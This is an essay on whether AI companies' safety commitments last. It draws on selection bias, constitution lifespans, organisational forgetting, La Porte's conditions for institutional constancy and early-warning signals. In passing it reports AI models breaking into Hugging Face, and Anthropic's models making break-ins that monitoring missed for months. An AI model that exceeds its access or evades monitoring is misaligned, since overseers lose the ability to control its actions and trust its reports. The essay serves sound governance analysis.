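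Suppose 200 companies adopt the same safety rule in the same year, and half later drift away from it. Over the next 40 years, ten of the drifting companies and two of the others have a disaster. At the end of that period, 40 of the drifting companies and 80 of the others are still in business. An investigator who studies only the 12 disasters will find drift in 83% of them, while a historian who studies only the surviving companies will find it in 33%. Both read the records correctly, but the rate among all 200 companies is 50%.

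Much of the evidence about safety arrangements is biased because researchers chose cases by their outcomes. They study *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse because something went wrong, and aircraft carriers and air traffic control because so little has gone wrong there. Todd La Porte, one of the founders of high-reliability theory, warns in *NASA Cultures* that the reliable organisations he and his colleagues studied were not a systematic sample. He adds that such a sample was impossible to draw because nobody knows how many of these organisations exist.

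For a fair comparison, researchers would list every organisation that adopted a certain kind of arrangement in a certain period, and they would do this before they knew the outcomes. They would follow all of these organisations, including those where little happened, and decide in advance what counts as a failure, because otherwise they could call any revision a collapse.

Research on rocket launches comes closer to this. strategy+business describes a study of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Because the data include the successes, the researchers could compare organisations that had failed with organisations that hadn't, and they found that those that had failed did better afterwards.

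For AI, the obvious group to study is the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Researchers could score all of them every year on the same promises, whether or not they had been in the news. But sixteen is a small sample, and the companies share rivals, suppliers and governments. One political change could make several drop the same promise at once, so their records would provide less information than those of sixteen independent companies.

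### What a clean record proves

Suppose an arrangement has the same chance, p, of failing in every year. Its chance of getting through n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher than this, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

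| Years without a failure | Highest plausible yearly failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

An arrangement that has gone three years without a failure may be excellent, but that record alone can't rule out that it is more likely than not to fail next year. Even 40 years without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 7.2% a year, which would give the arrangement only a 47% chance of lasting another ten years.

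The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is wrong if incentives change. Suppose an arrangement has a 1% chance of failing in a calm year and a 30% chance in a year of intense competition. It has a 67% chance of lasting through 40 calm years but only a 34% chance of lasting through three competitive ones. Surviving those 40 calm years would therefore be almost no evidence that it could survive intense competition.

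The number of hard tests an institution has passed is a better guide to whether it will last than its age. A hard test is an occasion when keeping the rule meant giving up something the organisation badly wanted. An institution that has lasted 40 years but faced only two hard tests, and passed both, could still have a failure rate as high as 78% per test. It would have to pass 14 in a row to bring that figure below 20%. Anthropic's implied promise to pause was never put to a hard test, because the company removed it before saying that any model needed the higher safeguards.

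### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are one of the few kinds of institution for which researchers have tried to count the failures as well as the survivors. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on constitutions around the world since 1789. They report a mean lifespan of 17 years in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, but in their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* they report that half last more than 19 years. The mean may be lower because it covers only constitutions that have ended, which would leave out very old ones such as the American constitution.

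A median lifespan of 19 years corresponds to a constant failure rate of about 3.6% a year, but failures seem to be more common early on. "There is a lot of infant mortality," Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau. If safety arrangements follow the same pattern, the ones at AI companies are now at the age when they are most likely to fail.

Surviving those years doesn't necessarily make an institution stronger. Suppose half of all new institutions have a 20% chance of failing each year and the other half a 2% chance. In the first year, 11% will fail. After ten years, most of the fragile ones have failed and the annual failure rate among the survivors is about 4%, although no institution has become safer.

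Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found three features associated with longer-lasting constitutions. More people took part in adopting them, so more people have a reason to defend them. They are easier to amend, so people who want a change don't have to replace the whole document. They are also more specific, which makes violations easier to recognise. Elkins and colleagues also found that wars and other crises put constitutions at risk, and they treat ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a main threat.

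The US constitution, the oldest still in force, breaks all three rules. It was written by a small group that ignored its instructions, it is short on detail, and it is extremely hard to amend, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Someone who studied only the American case would draw the wrong lessons about design. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's constitution of 1814 is in some ways a better model. Norway has amended it 316 times, in 67 separate years. They published this view through a programme funded by Norway's foreign ministry, but the number of amendments is not in dispute.

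These findings suggest that frequent revision is not always a sign of decay. Norway's constitution has lasted partly because people could correct it. The original text banned Jews from the country, and parliament removed the ban in 1851. Anthropic's eight revisions of its scaling policy in about three years are not in themselves a bad sign.

Unlike Anthropic's procedure, Norway's imposes a delay. A proposed amendment has to wait until after the next general election, and then needs a two-thirds majority. Politicians therefore can't use an amendment to get out of an immediate difficulty. An AI company could copy this by announcing any loosening of its framework at least one major release before the change took effect. Anthropic would then have had to propose its narrower security rule well before the model that first had to meet it, rather than eight days before.

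The data can't prove that design makes constitutions last, because countries where many groups can agree on a constitution are probably less divided to begin with. The end of a constitution is also easy to see, because another document or a dictator replaces it, whereas a company can remove the commitments in a safety framework without changing its name.

### Why collapse takes people by surprise

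Communist parties had governed Eastern Europe for about four decades when most of them lost power within a few months in 1989. In a survey the following year, about three-quarters of East Germans, many of whom had marched against the system, said the revolution had completely surprised them.

Kuran had explained such surprises earlier the same year in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People who come to dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. This makes the government look more popular than it is, even to the people who are pretending. Then some minor event makes the opposition seem slightly larger. A few people decide it is now safe to speak, which makes the opposition larger still and encourages others. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, because everyone can see how much discontent there was.

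In Granovetter's riot, an observer who knew everyone's threshold could have predicted the result. Kuran argues that thresholds are private and can change without any visible sign. Suppose the share of a company's staff who privately think its safety rule is pointless rises from 20% to 60% in two years, while the number who say so in meetings stays at two. A visitor would notice no change, but the company would be much closer to dropping the rule.

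Kuran's theory explains the surprise of 1989 better than it explains the timing. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that Poles and Catholics like to credit the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians credit the reformers who opened Hungary's border. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send Soviet troops also mattered, since it made protest far less dangerous. Kuran's theory is compatible with all of these explanations, but it is hard to test, because after any collapse a researcher can say that hidden discontent must have existed.

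Anonymous questions make it easier to test in advance whether staff are keeping safety concerns to themselves. Kuran told Mounk that people who falsify their preferences don't like doing it, so many should answer honestly if they trust that nobody can identify them. A company could ask its staff to toss a coin in private before answering whether they had held back a safety concern. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails answer honestly. If 60% of all staff say yes, about 50 of those 60 points come from heads and the other ten from the half who answered honestly. That means about 20% of staff have held something back, though nobody can tell which ones. With 400 answers, the margin of error on that estimate is about ten percentage points, so the method suits a large company better than a single team.

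Hidden opinions could also favour safety. More than 700 OpenAI employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but some may have had doubts they didn't want to express in front of colleagues. A public petition is poor evidence of how its signers would act if they thought most of their colleagues agreed with them.

### How safety fades after an accident

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler examined the idea that organisations learn from a serious error and then forget what they learned. They developed it from NASA's two shuttle disasters, which were 17 years apart, and tested it on drug companies.

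The study covered 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Forty-eight of them (33%) had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons or add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Over time they became less cautious and returned to other priorities. Polidoro said that no observation in the sample showed a company focusing equally on safety and on its other goals.

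This is stronger evidence than an accident inquiry because the researchers could compare companies that had a serious error with the 98 that did not. But patents and trials are only rough measures of what managers care about. A regulator may demand more trials after a drug causes harm, so part of the increase could be compulsory. A company that has just lost a product may also have less money to spend on new ones.

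UT Austin News lists reasons companies forget, including staff turnover, reorganisation, pressure from investors, new executives and a long run without errors. Most AI developers have experienced several of these in the past two years.

*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, turns the theory into a computer simulation. In their model, attention to safety jumps after an error and then fades, and knowledge follows with a delay. Companies that care more about safety have fewer errors, so they learn less from failure. The simulation contains no new data, but it shows how a good safety record can slowly weaken an organisation.

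OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when public concern was high. If AI companies behave like drug companies, their attention to safety is now near its peak. If that attention falls by 20% a year, and the arrangement works only while attention stays above 40% of the peak, the arrangement would stop working after a little over four years. An assessment in the first year would find nothing wrong.

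### La Porte's conditions for keeping a promise

La Porte has looked at what would stop an organisation from forgetting its commitments, partly because of nuclear waste, which somebody has to look after for at least 50 to 100 years. The managers who make the promises will have retired or died before anyone can tell whether the organisation kept them, so the usual threat of holding them responsible doesn't work. La Porte says the public instead wants "institutional constancy", which means that the organisation achieves, year after year, what it agreed to in the past, in the spirit of the original bargain.

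He lists eight conditions. The first four in the table concern the will to keep a promise, and the rest concern the ability to keep it.

| La Porte's condition | Nearest counterpart at AI developers |
|---|---|
| A formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement | Company charters; the safety frameworks themselves are open to revision |
| Senior leaders who publicly restate the commitment | Amodei's essays on slowing down, which a successor could contradict |
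| Norms that survive changes of staff and leadership | Untested, since founders still run most of the leading developers |
| Regulators and watchdogs that press the organisation to keep its word | State laws, the EU's AI Office and embedded evaluators, all recent |
| Technical and administrative capacity, with rewards for using it | Safety teams, which management can dissolve |
| Resources for passing knowledge to the next generation of staff | Little public information |
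| Money and analysts for studying effects on the future | Regular risk reports at Anthropic |
| The ability to spot early signs of failure and fix them | Monitoring, which missed three break-ins by Anthropic's models for months |

La Porte counts a management generation as 10 to 15 years, so no frontier safety framework has come close to outlasting one.

The list is a careful guess about what ought to matter. La Porte says that researchers have hardly studied constancy, and that he doesn't know how the organisations he observed became reliable. His examples include air traffic control and the US Navy's nuclear submarines, but he doesn't compare them with organisations that met the same conditions and still broke their commitments.

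His first condition also seems to conflict with the evidence on constitutions, which favours documents that people can change. The two are compatible if an organisation fixes its purpose and lets the details vary. But somebody then has to decide whether a new detail serves the old purpose, and AI companies usually decide this themselves.

### Could AI make institutions last longer?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the reasons institutions have changed or collapsed. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

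Their argument has three steps. First, an institution could store its goals perfectly, both as text and as a digital mind that can explain how the goals apply to a new situation. Second, it could give all its essential work to AI systems that share those goals and don't age, die or seek promotion. If a system's values began to shift with experience, the institution could restore an earlier copy or have several copies vote. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could defend itself against everyone else. They think it could then last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

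Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war. Other states fell to coups when soldiers or officials stopped obeying, or changed course when a leader died. Loyal AI systems would remove the risk of a coup by the institution's own staff, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Ageing may matter less than people expect, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if dictators didn't age.

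A much smaller version of this could help an AI company keep its own rules. An AI compliance officer could read every log, would own no shares, and could apply the framework as the people who wrote it explained it when they adopted it. If a manager asked for an exemption, the company could consult a copy that had never seen the arguments for earlier exemptions. This would address the problem NASA had with its O-rings, where it used each decision as the starting point for the next.

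Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise some of the objections themselves. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably share an institution's goals. They know of no convincing argument that systems that keep learning must change their values, but they can't rule out every way this might happen. They claim that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build one. An institution that lasts a million years could also preserve a terrible mistake, which they regard as a possible existential risk.

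Voting among copies works only if the copies make different mistakes. If three reviewers are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the majority will still be wrong 1% of the time, no better than a single reviewer.

The most serious difficulty in applying this argument to AI companies is that it assumes an institution wants to stay the same. A company that wanted to loosen its rules could retrain its AI compliance officer or switch it off, just as it can dissolve a safety team. The technology would keep a rule from being forgotten, but it would not protect the rule from the people who control the technology unless an outsider held the original copy and had a right to consult it.

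AI could also make institutions less stable before it makes them more stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if AI speeds up technological and political change, a single year could bring a great deal of upheaval. An arrangement that would once have faced one hard test in a decade might then face several in a year.

### Can early-warning signs help?

Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or a fishery is about to collapse, and the best known is slow recovery. A stable system returns quickly to normal after a disturbance. As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that pull it back weaken, so it takes longer to recover.

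The backlog of overdue safety tests behaves the same way. The table shows what happens as the rate of correction, c, exceeds the rate at which lateness spreads, a, by less and less. The last column gives the backlog's variance (a measure of how widely it swings) if random events also add to or reduce the backlog in every period. This variance is expressed as a multiple of the variance of a single period's events.

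| Lead of correction (c − a) | Periods for a backlog to halve | Variance of the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50 |

An observer could notice the slower recoveries and wider swings while the backlog was still shrinking. In an experiment published in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed, and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. They detected warning signs more than a year before the change was complete.

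Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that researchers who look for such warning signs in historical collapses will find too many. They simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they selected only the systems that had collapsed, the standard tests gave false alarms unusually often, because a run of bad luck that ends in collapse tends to look like a gradual loss of stability. The selection bias in disaster studies therefore also affects the search for warning signs.

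Boettiger and Hastings compared the mistake to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is guilty with the chance that they are guilty given the evidence. Suppose 5 of 100 safety arrangements are close to collapse, and a test flags 80% of those but also wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 23 arrangements, of which only four are close to collapse.

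AI companies also produce too little data. When correction is well ahead, with a lead of 0.30, an estimate of that lead from 20 observations has a standard error of about 0.16, so a fall to 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. No slowdown gives warning of a sudden shock, such as a new chief executive who abolishes the safety team in the first week.

Recovery time is still worth recording, because doing so takes little effort and a company should want to fix lapses quickly anyway. It would be more useful as a reason to ask questions than as a forecast. In Dulac and colleagues' simulation, trouble recruiting good safety engineers gave earlier warning than a growing number of waivers, but nobody has tested either sign at an AI company.

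### A forecast from 2024

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies "on their own can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." They reasoned that AI developers depend on investors and computing suppliers who won't tolerate safety rules that reduce returns. Critics replied at the time that a company that dropped such a policy would look hypocritical and might face legal trouble.

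Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that events in 2025 and 2026 confirmed the prediction. Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also cites OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

xAI is the clearest case. A week after setting its 50% limit on dishonesty, the company released a model that scored 71.9% on the test used for that limit, and said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

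In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from the previous model's 31.1%. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the update ran on the older model and that the older model's evaluations applied. A week later Google released a new model with its own safety documentation, which suggests that users had already been using the new model. The Midas Project exists to find such lapses, so this is a critic's reading.

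Hermle and Leicht's forecast was wrong if "discarded" means that companies abandon their safety frameworks entirely. All four companies still have frameworks, and Anthropic still applies the biological weapons safeguards it promised in 2023. But if the word means that companies drop or reinterpret an important commitment when it starts to get in the way, the forecast fits xAI and Anthropic well, and probably OpenAI and Google too.

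"Easily" was an exaggeration in Anthropic's case, since the company spent months on the change and published its reasons at length. Hermle and Leicht's economic reasoning also leaves some events unexplained, because a company that had to maximise profit would hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms or delayed training its next model by six weeks. They were also predicting what would happen to policies "on their own", before laws such as SB 53 gave developers' frameworks any legal force.

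The forecast that AI companies would weaken their safety promises got the direction right, and was more accurate than any forecast that the promises would hold unchanged. But one successful forecast is weak evidence that institutional collapse is predictable, because people quote old predictions when they seem to have come true. A fair test would gather all the forecasts people made about these policies in 2024, including the hopeful ones, and score them together. Forecasters could help by giving a date, a probability and a definition. "There is a 40% chance that Anthropic will weaken its biological weapons safeguards before the end of 2028" is a prediction somebody could mark right or wrong.

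### Questions to ask about an arrangement

- **How often has keeping the rule cost the company something it badly wanted?** A long record without hard tests says little, as the failure-rate calculation shows.
- **Can the people who find the rule inconvenient change it straight away?** Norway's amendments have to wait for an election. The evidence that flexible constitutions last longer covers many countries, but it is a correlation.
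- **Does anyone outside the company have both the access to find a breach and the power to punish it?** The nuclear industry had this and the chemical industry largely didn't, though the two differ in other ways as well.
- **Do staff say the same things anonymously as they do in meetings?** Kuran's theory makes a gap between the two a danger sign, but nobody has shown that it predicts the collapse of a company's safety rules.
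- **How long ago was the last serious incident, and has safety work shrunk since?** The drug company study supports asking this, and a company's own budgets and staff numbers could answer it.
- **Would the arrangement survive a new chief executive?** La Porte's conditions point to this question, and almost no leading AI developer has had to answer it yet.
- **Is the company taking longer to correct its lapses?** The theory is sound and has worked in a lake, but false alarms are likely and companies have few lapses to measure.
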